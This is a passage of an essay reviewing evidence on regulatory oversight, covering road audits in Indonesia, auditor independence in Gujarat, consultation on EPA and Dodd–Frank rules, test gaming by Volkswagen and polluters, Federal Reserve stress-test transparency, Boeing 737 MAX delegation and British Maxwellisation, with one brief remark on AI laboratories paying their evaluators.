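Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a different kind of notice. More than 600 Indonesian villages had received money to build roads, and some of this money tended to go missing. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Before building began, the government told a randomly chosen group of villages that it would certainly audit them.

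Olken measured the theft by having engineers dig samples out of the finished roads, work out what the materials and labour should have cost, and compare the total with what the village said it had spent. Roughly 28 per cent of the money was missing in villages that had not been promised an audit. Promising an audit cut that share by about 8 percentage points.

Advance notice did not undermine this check because auditors could still detect missing gravel, just as inspectors can still detect missing plutonium. The easiest way to prepare for the audit was to build a proper road. Announcing the audit also made the threat believable, as deterrence theory recommends when an inspector can visit often enough.

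Even with the audits, most of the money that would have gone missing still did. Officials who know they will be audited may still escape punishment, because auditors may find untidy paperwork without being able to prove theft. Some of the corruption also changed form, with project officials in the audited villages giving more jobs to their relatives.

Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' work. Some villages sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and some also handed out anonymous comment forms. On average, this had little effect on theft. Invitations reduced the theft of wages, which villagers had a personal reason to notice, but not the theft of materials, where most of the money went. It is easier for villagers to tell that a worker went unpaid than that a road is short of gravel. This is a practical problem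 for plans to balance an industry's influence by inviting the public to take part.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan persuaded the regulator to assign auditors at random to about half of 473 plants and pay them a fixed fee from a central fund (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

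Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence does not explain the old readings.

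Choosing and paying the auditor gives the overseen party far more influence over the evidence than knowing the date of a visit does, and AI laboratories choose and pay some of their outside evaluators. The regulator changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the repeat measurements together, so the trial can't show which of these changes produced the effect. An agency that adopted only the random assignment might get weaker results.

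Extra visits achieved much less in another Gujarat trial by the same four economists. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at half of 960 plants and chose the dates and targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator tended to punish only extreme polluters, and the random visits found few of them. Inspectors had already been using their knowledge of local plants to visit the dirtiest ones, some about ten times a year. The economists estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

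This qualifies the case for choosing inspections by lottery, which ignores what the inspector knows. A sensible plan would visit likely offenders more often while keeping dates unpredictable and giving every plant some chance of a visit.

### Voice, surprise and independence

The Vietnamese and Gujarati trials concern different stages of oversight, so they don't conflict even though one gave firms more say and the other took it away. The Vietnamese ministry asked firms about the rule but kept the final decision and gave them no part in choosing the auditor. An oversight body could do the same and still adopt the Gujarat reforms. The Vietnamese result supports only asking for comments, because nobody in that trial could negotiate or veto a clause.

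None of these trials randomly gave advance warning in the most worrying case, where an organisation has a lot to lose and can hide its violations within an hour, as some American coal mines could. The Danish hospitals had little to gain from a good result, and the evidence remained in the Indonesian roads. An agency could not reasonably cite the Danish result to justify telephoning such a mine in advance.

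The evidence on independence is stronger. In Gujarat the researchers compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same chimneys, whereas the Vietnamese result depends on guesses about factories that nobody entered. The gap between 7 and 59 per cent is also too large to attribute to a statistical method. Stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors has better experimental support than consulting more widely or abolishing advance notice.

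## What the records of rule-making and inspection show

No government has randomly assigned which industries may lobby it, so large-scale studies of consultation and surprise inspections have to use regulators' records, such as comment letters, meeting logs and inspection scores. These records cover far more organisations than the trials did, including some with much more to lose. But companies chose when to speak up and inspectors often chose whom to visit, so a pattern in the records usually has several possible explanations.

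### Who changes a draft rule?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) used almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American draft rules from 1994 to 2001 to compare what commenters wanted with what the final rules contained. Only comments from businesses had an important influence, and that influence was greater when businesses supplied a larger share of the comments.

These rules were obscure and drew about forty comments each. Business may have less influence on rules that get wide news coverage, because politicians and the press also put pressure on officials. The agencies may have been planning some of the changes anyway.

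Comments are only the public part of a consultation. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, traced 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants through the agency's files. EPA took about four years on average to produce a draft and another year and a half to turn it into a final rule. Before the draft appeared, it logged an average of 84 informal contacts (meetings, calls and letters) with industry per rule, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. Another 86 exchanges with industry per rule began with EPA's formal requests for information. The agency had no duty to log early contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

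One corporate official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about leading a nine-month effort to write a regulation for EPA. The company delivered 300 pages, including supporting data, before the agency had really started work.

The imbalance continued after publication. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 per cent. More than half of the rules received no comments from public interest groups. EPA then made changes it described as significant, about 13 per rule on average, and 83 per cent of them weakened the rule, usually by dropping a requirement. Rules that drew more industry comments had more weakening changes.

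Most of that tilt seems to come from who asked. EPA discussed about 22 significant requests per rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Those averages imply roughly 16 requests to weaken a typical rule and 6 to strengthen it. If EPA had granted both kinds at the same rate, 73 per cent of the changes would still have weakened the rule. Its greater willingness to grant industry's requests accounts for only the remaining 10 percentage points.

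All these figures are rough. Law students read EPA's explanations and marked each change as weakening or strengthening the rule. EPA seldom named who had asked for a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change and public interest groups for every strengthening one. They couldn't separate big changes from small ones. The students' markings were also inconsistent on some measures, most of all on the few changes that public interest groups had won.

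*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) looks at the early stage of the Volcker Rule, which stops banks with insured deposits from betting on the markets with their own money. The rule is part of the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Because of the publicity around the act, the agencies disclosed with whom they held meetings before publishing a draft. Banks, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93 per cent of those meetings.

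The public did comment on the Volcker Rule. The council of regulators studying how to carry it out received roughly 8,000 letters. But the public's letters averaged only 86 words, excluding form letters, according to *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011), a blog post about them. One typical letter read "Reinstate the Volcker Rule!", which gave officials no guidance on how to tell a forbidden bet from a legitimate trade.

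However, the number of meetings measures access, not influence. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, an opinion piece on the final version, counted at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with groups that wanted a strong rule, but concluded that the reformers had made a real difference. Eighteen meetings may be enough to make the case for a strong rule, and after a hundred meetings with banks, one more probably adds little.

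### Capture or correction?

The law students would have marked a change as "weakened" whether a factory won the looser limit with honest test results or with invented ones. The 83 per cent figure alone is therefore not proof that the industry captured EPA.

Such changes may be corrections. An EPA official told Coglianese that without early help from industry, the agency would work from textbooks and write ridiculous rules, because its staff would not properly understand what they were regulating. EPA also has a reputation for resisting the cruder forms of capture, such as gifts and promises of jobs, which is one reason Wagner and colleagues chose to study it.

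Daniel Carpenter had earlier warned that people diagnose capture too readily. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) studied who succeeds in changing American rules. Their database, described in *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, holds more than 260,000 comments on Dodd–Frank rules and covers lobbying by more than 6,000 organisations. Wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing the rules.

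The researchers traced much of that success to the quality of the comments. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* reports that companies worth over $10 billion used around 1,000 technical terms in a comment, while smaller companies used about 100. For each legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule. This suggests that agencies respond to expertise, and that rich companies can afford more of it. But the correlation can't rule out that the same companies also had better connections.

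Even if every change corrects a mistake, the rule can still end up biased. A draft might have twenty mistakes, ten that make it too strict and ten that make it too lax. The industry finds eight of the strict ones and proves its case each time, but nobody else has the staff to look for the lax ones. The final rule then has two mistakes that make it too strict and ten that make it too lax, although the agency was right to make all eight changes. This is information capture without any dishonesty, and a study that assessed each change separately would miss it.

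Court judgments provide an outside check on the toxic air rules. Environmental groups successfully challenged five of the six rules that Wagner and colleagues traced to a judgment. EPA had, for example, repeatedly refused to limit a pollutant if most of the industry had not already found a way to control it. This departed from what the law required, so overturning it is hard to describe as the correction of a technical error. But campaigners take the cases they expect to win, and Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules. The judgments therefore provide little evidence about the rest.

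Wagner and colleagues doubted that EPA had deliberately made its drafts too strict to leave room for bargaining. A court considers each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for having compromised with the industry, so padding a draft only adds points on which the agency could lose. They could not test the idea directly without seeing the agency's earliest drafts.

Walters (2019) studied every petition for a new or amended rule submitted to three agencies between 2000 and 2016, and found less to worry about. Business may have petitioned more than other groups, but the agencies were mostly unmoved and even-handed, although they could easily have given companies exactly what they wanted. But they tended to use petitions to soften existing rules gradually as technology or circumstances changed, which Walters thinks probably helped regulated companies most.

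Together, the records fit one-sided correction better than officials having been bought. The remedy would then be to pay someone to look for mistakes that make rules too lax. Refusing to hear from industry would leave all twenty mistakes uncorrected.

### Negotiating the rule instead

Another possible remedy is to bring the opposing sides together before an agency publishes a draft rule. In negotiated rule-making, which Congress endorsed in a 1990 statute, the agency convenes a committee of companies, state officials, campaigners and others to try to agree on a text. The agreed text then goes out for public comment as usual. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, since few people would sue over a rule they had agreed to.

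In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Coglianese tested whether negotiation made rule-making faster and reduced lawsuits. EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its other significant rules. Six of the 12 negotiated rules that EPA had finished drew lawsuits, compared with about 35 per cent of ordinary significant rules under two of the main environmental statutes. People had often put that second figure at 80 per cent, so there had been fewer lawsuits to prevent than supporters of negotiation thought.

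Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. At a rate of 35 per cent, 12 rules would lead to about four suits, and chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five. EPA also chose which rules to negotiate and may have picked the more contentious ones. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had long promoted the procedure, objected that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations and treated trivial suits like serious ones. Still, a large reduction in litigation should have been visible even in a sample this small.

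Negotiation may have other benefits. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants in both kinds of EPA rule-making. Those who had negotiated reported learning more, producing better rules and being more satisfied, though they had about the same influence over the agency. These are the opinions of people who had given months of their time to a committee and so had a reason to think it was worthwhile.

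### Pollution on the days that count

Inspection records raise a different problem, because even a good rule achieves little if companies obey it only while somebody is measuring. Zou compared satellite data with EPA's published monitoring calendar for 1,193 sites in 563 counties. Pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

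The most convincing evidence in Zou's study comes from monitors that closed. The monitoring calendar, which schedules one day in six, applies to the whole country, so Zou could keep comparing scheduled days with other days after a local monitor had closed. At 490 such sites, pollution was about 2.1 per cent lower on scheduled days while the monitor was running, and the gap disappeared after it closed. Pollution on scheduled days rose to the level of the other days, where pollution hardly changed. Somebody had therefore been reducing pollution on scheduled days without just moving it to the others.

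Zou also looked at more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants, most of them on the same calendar. No legal standard applied to those readings, so nobody had a reason to game them, and he found no gap.

More frequent checks seem to help a great deal. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and could have been zero, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites, in places far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day would remove the opportunity for gaming, but by EPA's figures from 1993 it cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day.

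A gap of 1.6 per cent barely affects a county's official average, but the 7 per cent gap that Zou found after bad months could matter. If it lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would report about 14.6 and pass the annual limit of 15. This estimate applies satellite figures to ground readings. The satellite measures the whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, so the effect on the official readings could be larger or smaller.

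Local officials can also leave a monitor switched off when pollution is high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for this. It found clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas with suspicious gaps in their data, so the Jersey City monitor was not the only one with such gaps.

### When the inspector walks in

American hospitals do not know when the Joint Commission, a body that accredits them, will visit, but staff know they are being watched once its surveyors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) uses these visits to test whether patients do better during a survey week. It covers patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. About 245,000 entered hospital during a survey week, and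 1.46 million did so in the three weeks before or after.

Of patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That amounts to about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks. At major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes.

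It is not clear what the staff did differently. The number of admissions, length of stay, infections and the standard measures of patient safety did not change noticeably. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* quotes Jena's suggestion that doctors make better decisions when they concentrate harder and face fewer interruptions. The lower end of the confidence interval is also close to zero, so the true effect may be very small.

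If the effect is real, even a surprise visit shows inspectors a slightly better hospital than patients usually get, because staff who had no time to prepare can still behave better while being watched. To see the usual standard of care, inspectors need evidence from before the visit, such as death rates or old records.

Restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County provide a more direct test of predictability. In *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, Makofske (2018) compared inspections that should have surprised restaurants with others that they had a better chance of expecting. The surprise inspections found 7.75 per cent more violations overall and 16.3 per cent more major critical violations, the worst category in the county's health code. Makofske had to infer what the restaurants expected, and other differences between the two groups of inspections could explain part of the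 result.

Las Vegas allows a neater comparison. Casinos, hotels and shopping malls there often contain several kitchens, and an inspector may check a number of them on one visit. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, noticed that only the first kitchen is surprised, because the others can hear that the inspector is in the building. They might have an hour to throw out old food and check the refrigerators. Comparing the first kitchen with the later ones is fair only if inspectors don't start with the kitchen they suspect most. The warnings resemble the telephone warnings in American coal mines, except that nobody has to break the law to pass them on. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) connected anticipation with weaker deterrence as well as missed violations. Staff who usually get a warning have less reason to keep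 a kitchen clean between visits.

### A car that recognised its test

To cheat on emissions tests, Volkswagen needed to know what the tests involved, but it hardly mattered when they took place. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, where the wheels turn but nobody steers, following a published pattern of speeds. According to EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 American cars, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

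Researchers at West Virginia University had already exposed the discrepancy by testing the cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported results for two Volkswagens and a BMW fitted with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the legal limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20, while the BMW generally stayed within it.

Regulators had good reasons to publish the test, because engineers need to know what their cars must achieve and nobody can compare two cars that took different tests. Their mistake was relying on the published test alone. Within days of its notice, EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which ones.

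The Volkswagen scandal shows how far cheating can go when switching between good and bad conduct takes no effort, though one case can't show how common such cheating is. A factory has to buy filter bags and slow its presses before a visit, whereas Volkswagen's software could change the car's behaviour instantly, every time.

### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but for years it often gave foreign factories that make medicines for Americans weeks of notice. The notice could be as long as 12 weeks, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Inspectors going abroad may need visas, translators and someone to let them into the plant, so notice was convenient for both sides. It also gave a plant time to clean up or to rewrite its records.

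In 2014 the FDA's office in India began a pilot in which inspectors arrived with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections given the agency's most serious grade rose by almost 60 per cent, a relative increase such as from 10 per cent to 16 per cent. The agency ended the pilot in 2015 and started new ones in India and China in 2022.

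The Indian result is large but hard to interpret. The plants inspected without notice were not chosen at random, and scandals at Indian drug companies had already made the FDA more suspicious. If inspectors were visiting worse plants or grading more harshly, the figure would have risen even with notice. The evidence that notice made the difference would be stronger if the same inspectors had visited comparable plants with and without it.

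In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more of its foreign inspections unannounced. It was then carrying out about 3,000 foreign inspections a year in more than 90 countries, and about 12,000 in the United States. The agency said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad, even though the foreign plants had been warned that inspectors were coming. This suggests that inspectors can still find serious problems at plants that have been warned, but it doesn't measure the effect of a warning, because foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways.

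The announcement also included a smaller change. The FDA said it would clarify that inspectors must refuse lodging and transport arranged by the companies they regulate. This may matter for secrecy, because a company that arranges an inspector's travel knows when the inspector will arrive.

### Why the Danish trial found no difference

The records do not necessarily contradict the Danish trial, in which hospitals did almost equally well whether or not they knew the date of their survey. Several of the effects in the records are small, and researchers could detect them only because the samples were enormous. The Danish hospitals that knew the date failed 3.5 per cent of the checks, and those that didn't failed 4.0 per cent. That is 14 per cent more failures, a larger relative difference than the 7.75 per cent in Los Angeles. If surprise had the same relative effect in Denmark as in Los Angeles,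 the failure rate would rise from 3.5 to about 3.8 per cent, and a trial with 23 hospitals could not have distinguished that rise from chance.

The American hospital study by Barnett and his colleagues also differed from the Danish trial in that it compared weeks with surveyors in the building to weeks without them. Every hospital in the Danish trial had surveyors on its wards when the results were recorded. If nurses take more care when somebody is watching, they would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

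Incentives explain some of the rest. The Danish hospitals had little to lose from a bad result, whereas an American county that fails the air standard can lose federal money for roads. In this respect the hospitals were like counties with clean air, where Zou found almost no gap.

A kitchen can also throw out old food within an hour, whereas most of the Danish checks concerned staff habits, which take longer to change. Nurses are likely to keep a habit once they have learned it, so advance notice of that kind of check may even help.

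Researchers also tend to look for gaming where they already suspect it, and Volkswagen is famous because it was caught. The records therefore probably exaggerate how much predictability matters to the average organisation. But they are a better guide than the Danish trial to organisations that are under real pressure and can hide a violation quickly.

The FDA could find out more than either. Its foreign inspections involve high stakes and records that somebody can alter overnight, conditions the Danish trial lacked. While it moves from announced to unannounced visits, it could choose at random which routine inspections change first, and publish what inspectors find in each group.

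## Three cases: bank stress tests, aircraft certification and public inquiries

The FDA inspects enough drug factories to run an experiment on consultation, but there are too few approvals of new airliners, inquiries into wars, or stress tests that set capital requirements for America's largest banks to do the same. The evidence on these three cases comes from case histories, which can show step by step how consultation went wrong, but not how often it does.

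### The Federal Reserve opens up its stress tests

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, runs its stress test every year. Officials choose how 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, would move in a severe recession, then enter these figures and data from each large bank into 21 models. Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must have. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets to 8.5 per cent at the worst point of the imagined recession. If a year of planned dividends comes to another 0.5 per cent, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5 + 0.5, or 4 per cent, on top of the basic minimum.

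Banks learned the scenario by 15 February each year, but the test used their balance sheets from the previous 31 December, so it was too late to adjust them. From 2019 the Fed also described the structure of its models, listed their main variables and gave loss rates for some sample loans, but it did not publish the models in full. The Federal Reserve (2023) said it wanted to be more open while keeping the test dynamic and effective.

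A bank could still challenge its own result, but this was hard to do without seeing the model. Goldman Sachs challenged its result in 2024 and won a cut in its buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent.

On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, sued the Fed together with the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups. Banking Dive reported their complaint that the Fed had adopted its models "in secret" and that unexplained swings in the results forced banks to hold spare capital that they could have lent. They wanted public comment on the design of the tests, not an end to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024). Hintze (2026) credits the lawsuit with spurring the reforms that followed. But the Fed had announced the day before the filing that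 it would seek comment on its models and scenarios, though it may well have expected the lawsuit.

The banks had a reasonable legal argument, because a model that determines a bank's capital requirement has much the same effect as a rule, and rules normally go through notice and comment. In the factory example, the inspectorate could publish the dust limit and keep the details of its visits secret. The Fed could not separate the two so easily, because the model it uses to test banks also sets the capital they must hold.

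In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish almost everything about its stress tests. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the staff memo behind the plan, listed each model's equations, variables, coefficients and assumptions, and the alternatives to it. The Fed would also publish draft scenarios each autumn for at least 30 days of comment. It would consult before any model change that would move one bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

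*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve's formal proposal, argued that with greater transparency, outsiders could find mistakes in the models, banks could plan ahead and investors could judge banks better. People might also trust the results more if they could check that officials hadn't aimed for a particular answer.

The proposal acknowledged that banks could also use the published models to cut their capital requirements without cutting their risks. Suppose a bank sells $10 billion of loans that would lose 6 per cent in a recession, as the model predicts. It then buys $10 billion of loans that the model predicts would lose 4 per cent, but that would actually lose 9 per cent. The bank's projected losses fall by $200 million, while its true losses in a recession would rise by $300 million. If many banks find the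 same error in the model, they will all own the same kind of bad loans when the recession comes.

Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted a "one-way ratchet" in which banks object where a model is too harsh and ignore where it is too lenient. Corrections to EPA's toxic air rules show a similar one-sided pattern. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. The Fed expected changes to its income model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the income model would rely on the industry's own estimates.

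He also thought the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to publish the models before publishing them, because it could not undo the disclosure if the comments showed that it was a mistake.

Barr also worries that a model will become outdated if officials must consult on every important change, and the formal proposal cites a precedent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, published a stress-test model in 2001 and then left it largely unchanged. The model failed to detect how weak the companies were becoming, and the government had to take them over in September 2008. The test also used too mild a fall in house prices, so publication was at most part of the problem.

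The Fed tried to limit gaming through its choice of dates. It would release the draft scenario around 15 October but test balance sheets from 30 September, although this meant using data that were three months older. Banks with large trading businesses also face a hypothetical market shock on a particular day. The Fed would now choose that day from a year instead of five months, which makes it harder for banks to adjust their positions beforehand. These measures should stop a bank from rearranging its books for one test, but they won't stop it from shifting its lending over several years towards whatever risks the published models underestimate.

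Consultation made little difference to the 2026 scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments, and the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final scenarios substantially similar to the drafts. It also froze the banks' capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models first. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had warned about.

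Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020. The scenario Barr saw in draft was at the mild end of the usual range, and the result could not change any bank's buffer, so the smaller fall is not good evidence that the banks had become safer or had learned to game the models.

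The Fed adopted its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with no material change in the overall level of requirements. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's last two stress test results. Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to making the requirements more predictable, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide" (quoted by Banking Dive).

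One change fits poorly with Barr's ratchet. The 2025 proposal had asked whether trading banks should face more than one market shock. Under the final rules they will face two a year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports a speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, had said that two new provisions came from public comments, so consultation can evidently add to a test. Finding out whether banks exploit the models will take several years of results and probably a real recession.

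The theory of model secrecy suggests the alternative of keeping the model secret and making the test easier. That might have reassured cautious banks, but it would not have addressed their complaint that they couldn't check how the Fed reached its figures.

### Boeing's own engineers

In a stress test, the banks supply data and Fed officials run the models. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA must find that a new design meets its safety rules before the aircraft can carry passengers, and for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' staff to make these findings on its behalf.

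Boeing chose and managed the people who did the certification work that the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX. Its unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down without pilot input. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could tilt the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it tilt the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time, based on readings from a single sensor.

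On 29 October 2018, false readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. False readings triggered it again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

Several official investigations found that important facts about MCAS had not reached the FAA staff who needed them. According to the inspector general, Boeing submitted no certification documents that detailed the 2016 change to MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decide on pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS as one complete system. FAA staff therefore could not independently judge whether Boeing planned to check it properly.

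The transport committee of the House of Representatives described a worse omission in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

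Boeing had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. Airlines wanted their pilots to switch from older 737s without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In a 2021 deal with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

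A manufacturer can also mislead a regulator that does its own checking, so delegation does not explain all of this. But the FAA's representatives at Boeing relied on Boeing for their pay and promotion, much as auditors under the old system in Gujarat relied on the factories they measured. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

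The FAA's acting head told Congress in March 2019 that ending delegation and doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An engineer who works on flight controls every day may also understand them better than an official who sees a new airliner every few years. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective overall. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in the decade before the MAX was grounded. Even the international panel thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays properly involved.

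Even better-informed officials might not have stopped the MAX. The FAA learned what MCAS could do after the first crash, and in December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve individual representatives, protects their right to speak to FAA staff directly and penalises managers who interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA must review critical features before it delegates them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but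 that managers could still affect a representative's salary and ranking in layoffs.

The FAA also took over the final sign-off of each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work in alternate weeks. If the agency compares the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing's staff find, it could learn more about delegation than it could from a single disaster.

### The practice named after Robert Maxwell

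British inquiries usually consult the people they criticise much later, after gathering the evidence and writing a draft. In 1969 the government appointed two inspectors to investigate Pergamon Press, Robert Maxwell's publishing company, after a takeover collapsed amid doubts about its profits. They reported in 1971 that nobody could rely on Maxwell to run a public company properly. He sued, arguing that they should have shown him their provisional criticisms first.

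He lost. The Court of Appeal held in 1974 that the inspectors had questioned him fairly about the substance of the case and did not have to show him their conclusions. Officials became cautious anyway, and the habit of sending out draft criticism became known as Maxwellisation. (After his death in 1991 it emerged that he had plundered his companies' pension funds, so the inspectors' opinion of him has aged well.)

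For inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005, consulting the people under scrutiny is now partly a legal requirement. The Inquiry Rules 2006 forbid the chairman to publish significant criticism of anyone who has not received a warning letter and had a reasonable chance to respond.

A reply can correct a wrong date, supply a missing document or undermine an inference that looked sound to the investigator. After an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people, the judge who led the inquiry accused the airline's executives of an organised deception. He relied partly on the chief executive's order to destroy spare copies of documents. The chief executive said he gave the order to prevent leaks to the press. In 1983 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, ruled that the judge had acted unfairly because nobody had warned the executives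 that they risked such a finding, so they had no chance to bring evidence against it. The ruling did not overturn his account of the cause of the crash.

Maxwellisation delays reports, although critics sometimes blame it for too much of the delay. The Iraq Inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, began in 2009, finished its public hearings in February 2011 and published its report in July 2016. It argued at length with the government over the release of cabinet records and of Tony Blair's messages to George W. Bush, and Chilcot would not send out the draft criticism until they had settled this. Replies then came in until the autumn of 2015, by which time families of soldiers who had died in Iraq were threatening to sue over the delay. Some replies raised new issues or referred to documents that the inquiry had not seen, which its staff had to check. Maxwellisation accounts for perhaps a year of the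 seven.

British regulators took three years to review the failure of HBOS, a bank that collapsed in 2008. They published in November 2015, after missing several target dates, and gave Maxwellisation, the practice of letting people respond to criticism before publication, as one of the reasons. They also needed permission to publish confidential material. Even an honest reply can benefit the people criticised by delaying the report until fewer readers care about it.

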